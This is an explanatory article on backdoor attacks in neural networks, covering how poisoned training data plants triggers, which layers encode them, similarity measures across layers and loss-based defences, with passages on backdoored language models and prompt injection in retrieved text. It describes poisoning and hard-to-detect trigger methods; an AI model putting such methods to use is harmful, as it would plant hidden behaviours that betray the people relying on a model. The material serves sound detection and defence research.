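# Where a neural network encodes a backdoor trigger: shallow layers, deep layers and the similarity of poisoned inputs

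## What a backdoor is, and three meanings of "where it is encoded"

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network performs about as well as an untampered one, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor. The trigger can be a sticker on a traffic sign, a faint picture laid over a photograph, a slight bend in the image or an odd word at the end of a film review. The most studied way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), although attackers can also alter the weights of a finished model. Anyone who wants to find or remove a backdoor has to decide which part of the network to examine, and published answers range from the first layer to the last.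 They vary partly because attacks and networks differ, and partly because "where is the trigger encoded?" can mean three different things.

### Planting a backdoor in an image classifier

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. They took photographs of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right grey, labelled the results "bird" and added them to the training set. They then trained on the mixture as usual. A person would probably take the grey pixel for part of a cloud.

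In this example, the grey pixel is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and a plane with the grey pixel is a poisoned input. An image without the trigger is a clean input. As few as 250 poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor. The poisoning rate, η, is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the total number of training examples, so 250 images give a rate of about 0.5%. Tran and colleagues report 5% because they divide by the number of images in the target class alone, so rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

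Clean accuracy is the share of clean test images that the network classifies correctly. Here it stayed at 92–93%, the level of a network trained on clean data. The attack success rate is the share of poisoned inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, and here it was close to 90%. It is the probability Pr[f(T(x)) = yₜ] over test images x, where T adds the trigger, f is the network and yₜ is the target class. If the test images include the target class, a network that ignored the trigger would still score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. Tran and colleagues tested only on images from the class they had poisoned. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and found that the size of the trigger influenced attack success more than the poisoning rate did.

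Training produces this behaviour because the trigger by itself predicts the label, so a network that detects it makes fewer errors on the poisoned examples. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how to build the same behaviour from separate parts, with an ordinary classifier, a second network that detects the trigger, and a final step that overrides the classifier whenever the detector fires. The backdoor would then be easy to locate. But the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add parts. The trigger detector has to share layers and weights with the ordinary classifier, which makes it hard to locate.

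### Types of trigger and ways of labelling

A few types of trigger recur throughout the literature:

- A fixed patch is the same small pattern in the same place in every poisoned image; researchers call this attack BadNets, after the paper by Gu and colleagues.
- A blended overlay mixes a whole picture k faintly into the image x, giving αk + (1 − α)x with a small α, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, did with a Hello Kitty cartoon.
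- Image warping adds no new content and instead shifts the existing pixels along a smooth, barely visible distortion field, the method of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*.
- A sample-specific trigger, in the attack known as SSBA or ISSBA, is faint noise in which an encoder network hides a short string, so that the noise differs from image to image (Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, introduced it).
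- An input-aware trigger comes from a generator network that computes a pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another, as Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, specify.

The patch and the overlay give all poisoned inputs a common set of pixel changes. With SSBA and input-aware triggers, the pixel changes vary from input to input, so anything the poisoned inputs have in common has to emerge inside the network. A trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

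Attackers also choose how to label the inputs they poison. In an all-to-one attack, every poisoned input gets the same target label, whatever its original class. In an all-to-all attack, an input from class i gets the label i + 1, and an input from the last class gets the label of the first. In an untargeted attack, poisoned inputs get random labels, because the attacker only wants the network to be wrong. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines all three schemes formally. The plane-to-bird example is narrower than all-to-one, since it poisons only one source class. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct and put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.

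The labelling scheme affects what the network has to compute. In an all-to-one attack the trigger alone determines the output, whereas in an all-to-all attack the output also depends on the original class. For example, a triggered 3 must be classified as a 4 and a triggered 7 as an 8, so the network cannot discard the ordinary content of the image on the way to the output.

### Layers and activations

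A network processes its input in a sequence of layers. In the simplest kind, layer l takes the previous layer's output aₗ₋₁ and computes

aₗ = φ(Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ),

where Wₗ and bₗ are weights and biases fixed by training and φ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. The vector aₗ is the layer's activation for that input, and a₀ is the input itself. A last step turns the final activation into a probability for each class. Layers near the input are shallow and layers near the output are deep, though each study draws the border where it likes.

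Shallow layers of an image classifier are usually thought to respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers to shapes built from these, and the deepest layers to whole classes. A trigger made of a few bright pixels should therefore show up early. Gu and colleagues found this in one network but not in another. The first network read handwritten digits, and its trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. Its first layer had filters (small weight patterns that the network slides across the image) that seemed dedicated to the trigger. The second network classified US traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger. It had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. Gu and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the data. The trigger on the digits never moves, whereas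 the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may have to build its sticker detector over several layers.

### Three questions under one name

Finding a filter or a neuron that responds to the trigger does not settle how much it matters to the backdoor, or whether the wrong class has already won at that point. A question about where the trigger is encoded can mean any of these:

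- At which layer can an observer tell poisoned inputs from clean ones by their activations? This is a question about separability.
- On which layers does the backdoor depend, in the sense that changing them weakens or strengthens it?
- At which layer does the trace of the trigger turn into the wrong output?

Testing separability requires only recording activations and comparing them. Testing dependence requires an intervention, which means changing weights or activations and checking whether the backdoor still works. In their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the sticker neurons by ten, then retrained the final layers to classify Swedish signs. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker was 49.7%, compared with 61.6% without the tenfold change, while accuracy on clean signs fell only from 74.9% to 71.3%. So those neurons contribute to the backdoor's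 effect as well as responding to the sticker. Answering the question about the output requires a way to measure how far an intermediate activation already favours the target class.

In a vision transformer, the answers can differ widely. The network cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each. It adds another token, [CLS], which collects information from the others and whose final value determines the predicted class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) measured the trigger direction at each layer, which is the average change in the activation when the trigger is added to an image. The paper then added that direction to the activations of clean images and counted how many flipped to the target class. With a BadNets patch in a small transformer, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers,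 while adding it to [CLS] alone worked only in the last few.

So the trigger is present in the image tokens almost from the start but controls the deciding token only near the end. This backdoor is shallow if we mean where the trigger can be detected, but deep if we mean where it becomes a prediction. Adding the trigger to the pixels also flips the prediction, so success in the first layers shows that the direction can still replace the trigger there, but does not show whether those layers have processed it.

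Karayalçin and colleagues tested dependence separately. In 33 backdoored models of a larger transformer, they removed one trigger direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The average attack success rate dropped from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is strong evidence that the backdoor depends on the direction, but it does not identify a particular layer, because they removed the direction from all layers at once.

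In convolutional networks, too, poisoned inputs are easiest to spot at an earlier layer than the one where they most resemble the target class. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) found that poisoned inputs move away from clean inputs of the target class until a point in the second half of the network, then move towards that class once the trigger takes effect.

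### Where the early detectors looked

The first two detectors to use activations, both from 2018, tested only for separability, and both used a late layer. Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*) trains a network on the suspect data and records the activation of the last hidden layer for every training example. It then sorts the examples by class, compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. A clean class tends to split into clusters of similar size. In a poisoned class, the poisoned examples almost always fell into a different cluster from the clean ones, so a cluster much smaller than the other is suspect. The method also worked on text, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive film reviews labelled as negative.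 It assumes that poisoned inputs and clean inputs of the target class receive the same label for different reasons, and that the difference is still visible just before the output.

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, treats the poisoned examples in a class as outliers. It subtracts the class's average activation, finds the direction in which the remaining activations vary most, scores each example by its squared extent along that direction, removes the highest scorers and retrains. By the underlying theorem, this works if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned examples is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction. With ε at 5%, the averages have to lie about eleven σ apart, and a smaller share requires a wider gap. Raw pixels vary far too much for that, and the method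 failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the images. They assumed that training amplifies the trigger's signal because it is so useful for predicting the label. Many of the later layers gave good results, and they chose the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers with a shortcut around it) because on average it let them remove the most poisoned images.

Chen and colleagues justified using only the last hidden layer by arguing that early layers hold "low-level" features, which carry little information about poisoning and may only add noise. On handwritten digits, detection improved when they used that layer alone. Yet Gu and colleagues had found filters for the trigger in the first layer of a network with the same number of convolutional and fully connected layers, and Chen and colleagues' digit attack followed the same method, with a pattern in the bottom right corner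 and all-to-all labels. The two findings are compatible because a few first-layer filters can respond to the corner pattern while most of the activation still reflects the shape of the digit, so the poisoned images do not yet form a separate group. The last hidden layer later proved unreliable for detection, and Hou and colleagues found that the layer at which poisoned and clean inputs separate depends on the attack.

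## Measuring how alike poisoned inputs are at each layer

The layer at which poisoned and clean inputs separate depends on the attack, so an analyst cannot choose one layer in advance. One alternative is to measure how similar the activations of poisoned inputs are to one another at each layer. Photographs of a plane and a frog normally produce activations with little in common. If both contain the trigger and the network responds to it, their activations should share a component that those of the clean photographs lack. Guan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, used this measurement to distinguish triggers that show up in shallow layers from those that show up only in deep ones.

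### The procedure

The analyst has to know which inputs are poisoned, so the measurement is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to searching for an unknown one. It has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of poisoned inputs, preferably from different original classes so that ordinary image content does not make them similar, and pairs of clean inputs for comparison.
2. Run every input through the network and record its activation at each layer of interest.
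3. Compute the similarity of each pair at each layer.
4. At each layer, compare the average for the poisoned pairs with the average for the clean pairs.
5. Repeat the measurement on copies of the network saved after successive epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), using the same inputs each time.

The last step is included because training changes the weights, and therefore the activations, so a similarity that is missing after one epoch can appear after three.

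How the analyst records activations can affect which layer appears to encode the trigger. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each filter, with one number per position in the image. The analyst can join the grids into one long vector, which keeps the positions, or average each grid into a single number, which discards them. If two images have the same patch in different corners, their long vectors may look dissimilar while their averages look alike, so averaging can make the trigger appear to be encoded in a shallower layer than it is.

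### The synchronization score

The synchronization score of two inputs x and x′ at layer l is the inner product of their activations:

Sₗ(x, x′) = ⟨fₗ(x), fₗ(x′)⟩.

fₗ(x) is the activation of layer l for input x, and f₀(x) is the input itself. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

In a toy example, each input has four coordinates. The first two hold the image's ordinary content, and a trigger can appear in the last two. The inputs (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0) have different content but the same trigger, a 2 in the third coordinate. Their score at the input is 0 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 4, all of it from the trigger.

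The trigger can also appear in different positions, as in the inputs (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 2). These have no non-zero coordinate in common, so their score at the input is 0. Suppose the next layer copies the first two coordinates and adds the last two together. It outputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the score rises to 4 because the layer treats the two trigger positions as equivalent.

Guan and colleagues turn this difference into two definitions. They use a threshold εₗ for each layer and a border λ between shallow and deep layers:

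- A pair is shallow-synchronized if Sₗ(x, x′) ≥ εₗ at a layer l with 0 ≤ l ≤ λ.
- A pair is deep-synchronized if Sₗ(x, x′) ≥ εₗ at a layer l with λ ≤ l ≤ L, where L is the last layer, and Sₕ(x, x′) < εₕ at every earlier layer h.

If all the thresholds are 3 and only the input counts as shallow, the pair with the fixed trigger is shallow-synchronized and the pair with the moving trigger is deep-synchronized. The shallow and deep ranges both include layer λ, so a pair that first reaches its threshold there meets both definitions. Anyone applying the definitions has to assign that layer to one range.

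### Inner product, cosine similarity and displacement

The inner product suits Guan and colleagues' purpose because it appears in an estimate of how much training on one input reduces the error on another. Its drawback as a measure of similarity is that it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. Multiplying (1, 0, 2, 0) by ten raises its score with (0, 1, 2, 0) from 4 to 40, although neither vector changes direction. Clean inputs with long vectors can also outscore poisoned ones, as do (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0), which contain no trigger and score 6.

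The effect can be large in real images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If two images are plain grey, with every number at 0.5, their score at the input is 768. Adding a white patch of three by three pixels to the same corner of both raises the score to 788. Lightening both images slightly instead, to 0.55 throughout, raises it to 929. Differences in brightness can therefore hide a small patch until the network has amplified it.

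Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Stretching either vector doesn't change it. The toy pair with the fixed trigger has a cosine of 0.8 and the clean pair that scored 6 has a cosine of 0.6, so the poisoned pair now scores as more alike.

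A language-model experiment shows how much the choice of measure can affect detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by an expressed obsession with Harry Potter. It divided a pool of prompts into 518 groups of ten and scored each group for how far its activations diverged, once by cosine distance and once by a measure that includes length. A group about Harry Potter, but without the obsession, scored 6.16 standard deviations above the average group by cosine distance and 3.24 by the other measure. These scores did not compare pairs of poisoned inputs, but length can cause the same problem in those comparisons. Cosine similarity ignores length, though, and a trigger that mainly makes some neurons respond more strongly may change an activation's length more than its direction, so it is safer to report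 both measures.

Neither measure separates the trigger from the rest of the input. As Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, point out for language models, the prompt itself can confound a direct comparison of triggered inputs. Their remedy is to run the same input with and without the trigger and subtract. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, do the same in image classifiers. The paired displacement of an input x at layer l is

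bₗ(x) = fₗ(T(x)) − fₗ(x),

where T adds the trigger. The analyst then computes the cosine between the displacements of two different inputs. (The average of many displacements is the trigger direction.) In the toy example, the displacement is what remains after setting the first two coordinates to zero:

| Pair | Inner product | Cosine | Cosine of displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0): different content, same trigger | 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
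| (10, 0, 20, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0): one vector ten times longer | 40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 2): same content, trigger in different places | 9 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0): no trigger | 6 | 0.60 | none |

The two inputs with the same content have a high inner product and a fairly high cosine similarity even though their triggers do not overlap. Only the displacements show that the triggers have nothing in common at this layer.

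Displacements also help explain why a warp is harder to detect than a patch. Suppose a warp shifts everything one place to the right. It turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0), a displacement of (−1, 1, 0, 0), and it turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0), a displacement of (0, −1, 1, 0). The warp is the same in both cases, but the cosine between the displacements is −0.5. The two images share an operation rather than a set of pixel changes, so their displacements can line up only after some layer has detected the operation.

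Computing a displacement requires the clean and poisoned versions of the same input. When only separate sets of clean and poisoned inputs are available, Ahlers and colleagues subtract the average clean activation from the average poisoned one. Ordinary content then cancels out only to the extent that both sets contain a similar mix of images. If a trigger barely changes a layer's activation, the displacement is short and its direction may be mostly noise, so its length is worth reporting next to the cosine.

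### BadNets and WaNet

Guan and colleagues plotted synchronization scores for poisoned and clean inputs from epoch 0 to epoch 8 at three convolutional layers, labelled Conv1-1-2, Conv2-1-2 and Conv3-1-2. The labels match WideResNet-16, the 16-layer convolutional network they used for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Its convolutional layers form three groups, and the plot shows one layer from each.

With BadNets, the poisoned inputs scored clearly higher than the clean ones from Conv1-1-2 onwards. With WaNet, the poisoned inputs were distinguishable only in deep layers. Guan and colleagues therefore class BadNets inputs as shallow-synchronized and WaNet inputs as deep-synchronized.

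The figure's score axis has no numbers, so a reader can see which curve is higher but not by how much, and cannot check either curve against a threshold. The three layers give only a rough idea of where WaNet inputs start to become similar. Conv1-1-2 is an early layer but not the first, so the plot cannot show whether BadNets inputs already stand out before it.

Ahlers and colleagues support the same ordering with a different measurement. They took 100 images with and without the trigger, averaged the displacements at five points in an 18-layer network, and subtracted that average from the activations of poisoned images. They then counted how often the network returned the true class. If the displacements pointed in unrelated directions, subtracting their average would do little for any single image, so a high success rate suggests that they align. The table gives accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10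 images in per cent:

| Attack | No correction | After first convolution | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended overlay | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| WaNet | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-aware | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

For BadNets and the blended overlay, one average displacement works from the start. For WaNet it works only from the second block, and for input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, only after the last block. WaNet showed the same jump between the first and second blocks on German traffic signs (from 21.4% to 96.1%) and in a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 (from 9.4% to 85.2%). The second of the four blocks is around the middle of the network, so "deep" for WaNet doesn't necessarily mean close to the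 output.

This evidence is indirect, because Ahlers and colleagues state that displacements align strongly in at least one layer but report no similarities between pairs. They suggest that accuracy drops in the final columns because late layers have discarded some of the image content the network needs to recover the true class, so the drop doesn't show that the displacements stop aligning. Early layers still contain that content, so the failures there are better evidence that the displacements do not yet align.

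Jebreel and colleagues compared inputs with a class average instead of with each other, and also found smaller gaps for WaNet than for other attacks.

### The problem of the shared label

In an all-to-one attack, poisoned inputs share a label as well as a trigger. The deep layers of a classifier represent inputs of the same class similarly, whether or not they contain a trigger. Two poisoned inputs can therefore have similar representations in a deep layer simply because the network assigns both to the same class, such as "bird".

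Poisoned pairs can be much more similar than clean pairs on average if the clean pairs come from mixed classes. With ten classes of equal size, a random pair of clean inputs belongs to the same class about one time in ten. Suppose that at some deep layer the similarity is 0.8 for two inputs that the network puts in the same class and 0.1 for any other pair. Random clean pairs then average 0.17. Poisoned pairs would average 0.8 even if the layer retained nothing of the trigger except the class it leads to.

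The fair baseline is therefore pairs of clean inputs from the target class. Guan and colleagues do not say which pairs they used, how many there were, or whether their clean pairs shared a class. Their WaNet result is more open to doubt than their BadNets result, because the gap between poisoned and clean pairs appears only in deep layers, where a shared label could also produce one. The BadNets result concerns shallow layers, where labels have little influence.

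Their figure offers a partial check because it includes a third attack, designed to be hard to detect, whose poisoned inputs also share a target label. In the CIFAR-10 tests this backdoor worked on 98.65% of poisoned images, yet the scores of its poisoned inputs could hardly be separated from those of clean inputs, even in deep layers. A shared label evidently does not always create a visible gap there. But the figure covers only the first few epochs, and the network fits these poisoned inputs more slowly than those of most other attacks, so the label may not have had time to shape their activations.

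Clean pairs from the target class are a strict baseline because they share ordinary content. Two birds both have wings and beaks, but a poisoned plane and a poisoned frog may share little besides the trigger. Poisoned pairs may therefore be no more alike than clean pairs, even when the layer represents the trigger clearly. It helps to add mixed pairs, each with one poisoned input and one clean input from the target class. If mixed pairs are less alike than both poisoned pairs and clean pairs, the layer still separates poisoned inputs from clean ones.

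An all-to-all attack allows a better test because a triggered 3 and a triggered 7 get different labels, 4 and 8. If those two inputs are more alike than a clean 4 and a clean 8, a shared label cannot be the reason. However, 3s and 7s may resemble each other more than 4s and 8s do, which could be checked by also comparing the same 3 and 7 without the trigger.

Another approach is to identify the ordinary features of the class and measure them separately. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, learn a mask for each class. The features it keeps should be enough to recognise the class, and the remaining features should not be. They then take the cosine similarity between an input's features and the masked features of each clean example, set negative values to zero and average the results. They use this average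 to steer a backdoor detector away from ordinary class features, but it could also indicate how much of a poisoned input's activation looks like that of an ordinary member of the target class.

Paired displacements do not remove the problem either. Suppose a deep layer represents planes as (1, 0, 0), ships as (0, 1, 0) and birds as (0, 0, 1), and the trigger moves both a plane and a ship to (0, 0, 1). The displacements are (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5 only because both inputs end at the same point. The raw activations of the two poisoned inputs are identical and have a cosine of 1, so the two measures can also give different results for the same inputs.

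Iwahana and colleagues faced the same problem in language models and tested for it. They planted two backdoors that each made a model comply with harmful requests, then compared the two triggers' average displacements layer by layer. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings of letters, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. Since both triggers led to similar answers, the answers alone might have explained the similarity.

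As a control, Iwahana and colleagues used an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to make the model comply without either trigger. On 16 prompts where the answers closely matched, the two triggers' displacements resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. On four other prompts, the triggers led to clearly different answers, but their displacements were still similar in the middle and later layers. These samples are small, and the researchers treat the four-prompt result as supporting evidence rather than a definitive test. The design would also work for image classifiers, where researchers could reach the same output another way and check whether that produces the same similarity.

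### Comparing layers and setting thresholds

A synchronization score of 50 at one layer and 20 at another does not show that inputs are more alike at the first layer. The layers have different numbers of coordinates. In a WideResNet, for example, each group of layers normally outputs half as many numbers as the group before it. The weights can also stretch or shrink activations from one layer to the next. Many networks also replace negative values with zero after each layer, so even unrelated inputs have inner products of zero or more.

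Cosine similarity corrects for length but not for these differences in the background level. A better comparison expresses the poisoned average relative to clean pairs at the same layer:

z = (poisoned average − clean average) / standard deviation of the clean pairs.

For example, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the average group of prompts had a cosine distance of 0.00169, with a standard deviation of 0.000387. The Harry Potter group's distance was only about 0.004, which would look negligible without this background but is 6.16 standard deviations above the average. When similarity is measured over pairs, the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, since 4,950 pairs can come from just 100 images.

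Similarities between averages can be much higher than similarities between single inputs, so the two are not comparable. Suppose every displacement is the sum of a shared part and an individual part of equal length, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Two single displacements then have a cosine of 0.5, while two averages, each over 50 such displacements, have a cosine of 0.98 because the individual parts largely cancel. The high values that Iwahana and colleagues report come from averages over 50 examples, so they do not show that single displacements are equally close.

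The choice of thresholds can decide whether a pair counts as shallow or deep. In the toy example, lowering ε₀ from 3 to 0 makes the pair with the moving trigger shallow-synchronized, because its score of 0 now reaches the threshold. If every threshold is raised to 5, neither pair is synchronized at any layer. Guan and colleagues give no values for the thresholds or for λ. Their definitions also don't mention clean pairs, although their figure relies on a comparison with clean inputs. Setting εₗ at the 95th percentile of scores for clean pairs from the target class would be one way to build that comparison into the definitions. Plotting the similarity at every layer requires no cutoff.

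A layer may encode what distinguishes poisoned inputs from clean ones even if the poisoned inputs are not very similar to one another there. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts with hidden instructions inside retrieved text, an attack that needs no backdoor. In the language model Mistral 7B, the activations of these prompts were more spread out than those of clean prompts. Yet a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, told them apart with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer. The same could be true of inputs poisoned with a backdoor trigger, so it makes sense to train a simple classifier at each layer as well as comparing pairs of inputs.

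## Why poisoned inputs that look alike to the network are learned first

When poisoned inputs produce similar activations, a training step on one also tends to lower the network's error on the others, so the network can learn the whole group quickly. This may explain why networks often learn poisoned examples before most clean ones. If so, a network should learn a trigger sooner when the poisoned inputs are already similar in shallow layers. There is good evidence for the general effect, but less for the role of depth.

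### The early drop in loss

The loss of a training example measures how badly the network currently does on it. For a classifier, it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the example's label. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 10%, the same as a blind guess among ten classes. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones in the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher poisoning rates. Their explanation is that the attacker adds an explicit link between the trigger and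 one class, which is easier to learn than the ordinary task.

The simple defence this suggests, removing the examples with the lowest loss, did not work well on its own. When Li and colleagues ranked the examples after epoch 20 of a BadNets attack and took the lowest 1%, only 26% were poisoned, compared with 10% expected from a random draw. By then the loss on many clean examples was just as low. Individual poisoned examples can also have a high loss even when the average is low, and some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

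They therefore changed the training so that whenever an example's loss fell below 0.5, the next step pushed it up again. This held the clean examples near 0.5, while the poisoned ones still dropped below it. All of the isolated 1% were then poisoned. In a later stage, they made the network unlearn the backdoor by training it to increase the loss on the isolated examples. The attack success rate for BadNets dropped from 100% to 3%, and the average over ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

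Later defences refined the selection. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists one that repeatedly divides the data into clean and poisoned pools and another that reduces false positives step by step. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deliberately strengthens the backdoor by training on the half of the data with the lower loss, so that even more of the lowest-loss examples are poisoned.

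Networks do not learn every backdoor first. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, confirmed the early drop in loss on poisoned examples in most of its settings, but with BadNets this loss fell more slowly than the loss on clean examples. The likely reason is data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images and may destroy a small trigger patch. Li and colleagues had trained their backdoored networks without it. Hou and colleagues found that networks do not learn all-to-all and untargeted backdoors quickly either. For language models of program code, *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) describes models learning the dominant features of the data first and the trigger later.

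### How one example helps another

To explain the early drop, Guan and colleagues estimated how much training on one example reduces the loss on another. The gradient of an example's loss, ∇ℓ, is a vector with one number per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on example x′ moves the weights by −β∇ℓ(x′), where β is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on another example x then falls by approximately

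r(x′; x) ≈ β⟨∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x′)⟩.

This quantity is the influence of x′ on x. For example, a network might have two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradients for the two examples are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the influence is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so a step on either example lowers the loss on the other. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the influence is zero. If they are (2, 1) and (−2, 0), it is −0.4, and a step on either example raises the loss on the other.

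Guan and colleagues took the estimate from earlier research on tracing the effects of training data. They checked it on 250 random pairs of CIFAR-10 training examples in two networks, ResNet-18 and the much smaller LeNet-5. The estimated reductions were close to the actual ones. However, at a poisoning rate of 10%, only two or three of 250 random pairs would consist of two poisoned examples, so the check provides little evidence of how accurate the estimate is for those pairs.

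*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) connected learning speed with influence. It measured how steeply the loss on poisoned examples falls as a model gradually learns them, and used the slope to indicate how vulnerable the model is.

### The gap between poisoned and clean examples

The next step is to average the influence over the whole training set. Let r_bb be the average influence of one poisoned example on another, r_cc the average between clean examples, and r_bc the average between a poisoned and a clean example. The last is the same in both directions because the inner product is symmetric. A share η of the training examples is poisoned, so the average loss reductions are:

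- for poisoned examples, η·r_bb + (1 − η)·r_bc;
- for clean examples, (1 − η)·r_cc + η·r_bc.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the theorem of Guan and colleagues:

gap = η·r_bb − (1 − η)·r_cc + (1 − 2η)·r_bc.

A positive gap means the loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Suppose η = 0.1, r_bb = 3, r_cc = 0.05 and r_bc = 0.02. The loss then falls by 0.318 on an average poisoned example and by 0.047 on an average clean one, a gap of 0.271. Almost all the gap comes from the influence of poisoned examples on one another.

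Clean examples usually outnumber poisoned ones, so r_bb has to be much larger than r_cc for the gap to be positive. If we ignore the cross term, it has to be more than (1 − η)/η times as large, which is 9 times at a poisoning rate of 10% and 99 times at 1%. In the example, r_bb is 60 times r_cc, which is enough at 10% but not at 1%. At 1% the first two terms are 0.03 and 0.0495, and only the cross term of 0.0196 keeps the gap just above zero. The gap grows with the poisoning rate, which agrees with the finding that networks learn poisoned examples faster at higher rates. However, the calculation holds the three averages fixed, whereas in a real network they change during training and probably with the poisoning rate too.

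Guan and colleagues also measured the three terms on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1. In the early epochs, η·r_bb was by far the largest term for BadNets, WaNet and a blended overlay. The vertical axis of their plot runs to 0.4 for BadNets but only to about 0.1 for the other two, so the influence seems several times stronger with the BadNets patch.

Two gradients have a large inner product if they are long and point in similar directions. *BackdoorBench* measured both properties during training with a blended overlay. For each weight, it divided the squared average of the gradient by its variance over the examples. This ratio is high when the examples' gradients change the weight in the same direction. It was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones, especially early in training, and the poisoned examples' gradients were also much longer. Both differences remained at a poisoning rate of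 0.1%, but the poisoned examples were too few to dominate the updates, as the factor η in the theorem implies.

*BackdoorBench* attributes the agreement to the shared label, since all poisoned examples push the network towards the same class, while clean examples push it towards different ones. The label can't be the whole explanation, because the clean images in any one class also share a label, yet the network takes longer to learn them. The two groups are about the same size when 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, which gives 5,000 poisoned images. The network presumably learns the poisoned images faster because images with the same trigger have more in common than, for example, photographs of birds.

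### Splitting the influence by layer

The theorem does not mention layers. To bring them in, Guan and colleagues considered a simple case, a fully connected network with a single output. In such a network, the effect of one weight on the output is the product of two numbers: the activation that enters through the weight and the sensitivity of the output to the neuron that receives it. The inner product of two gradients therefore splits into separate factors at each layer:

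r(x′; x) ≈ β · e(x)e(x′) · Σₗ Sₗ₋₁(x, x′) · Gₗ(x, x′).

Here e(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which reflects how wrong the network still is on x. Sₗ₋₁ is the synchronization score of the two activations that enter layer l. Gₗ is the gradient factor, the inner product of the two sensitivities at layer l. The sum runs over all layers, starting with S₀, the score of the raw inputs.

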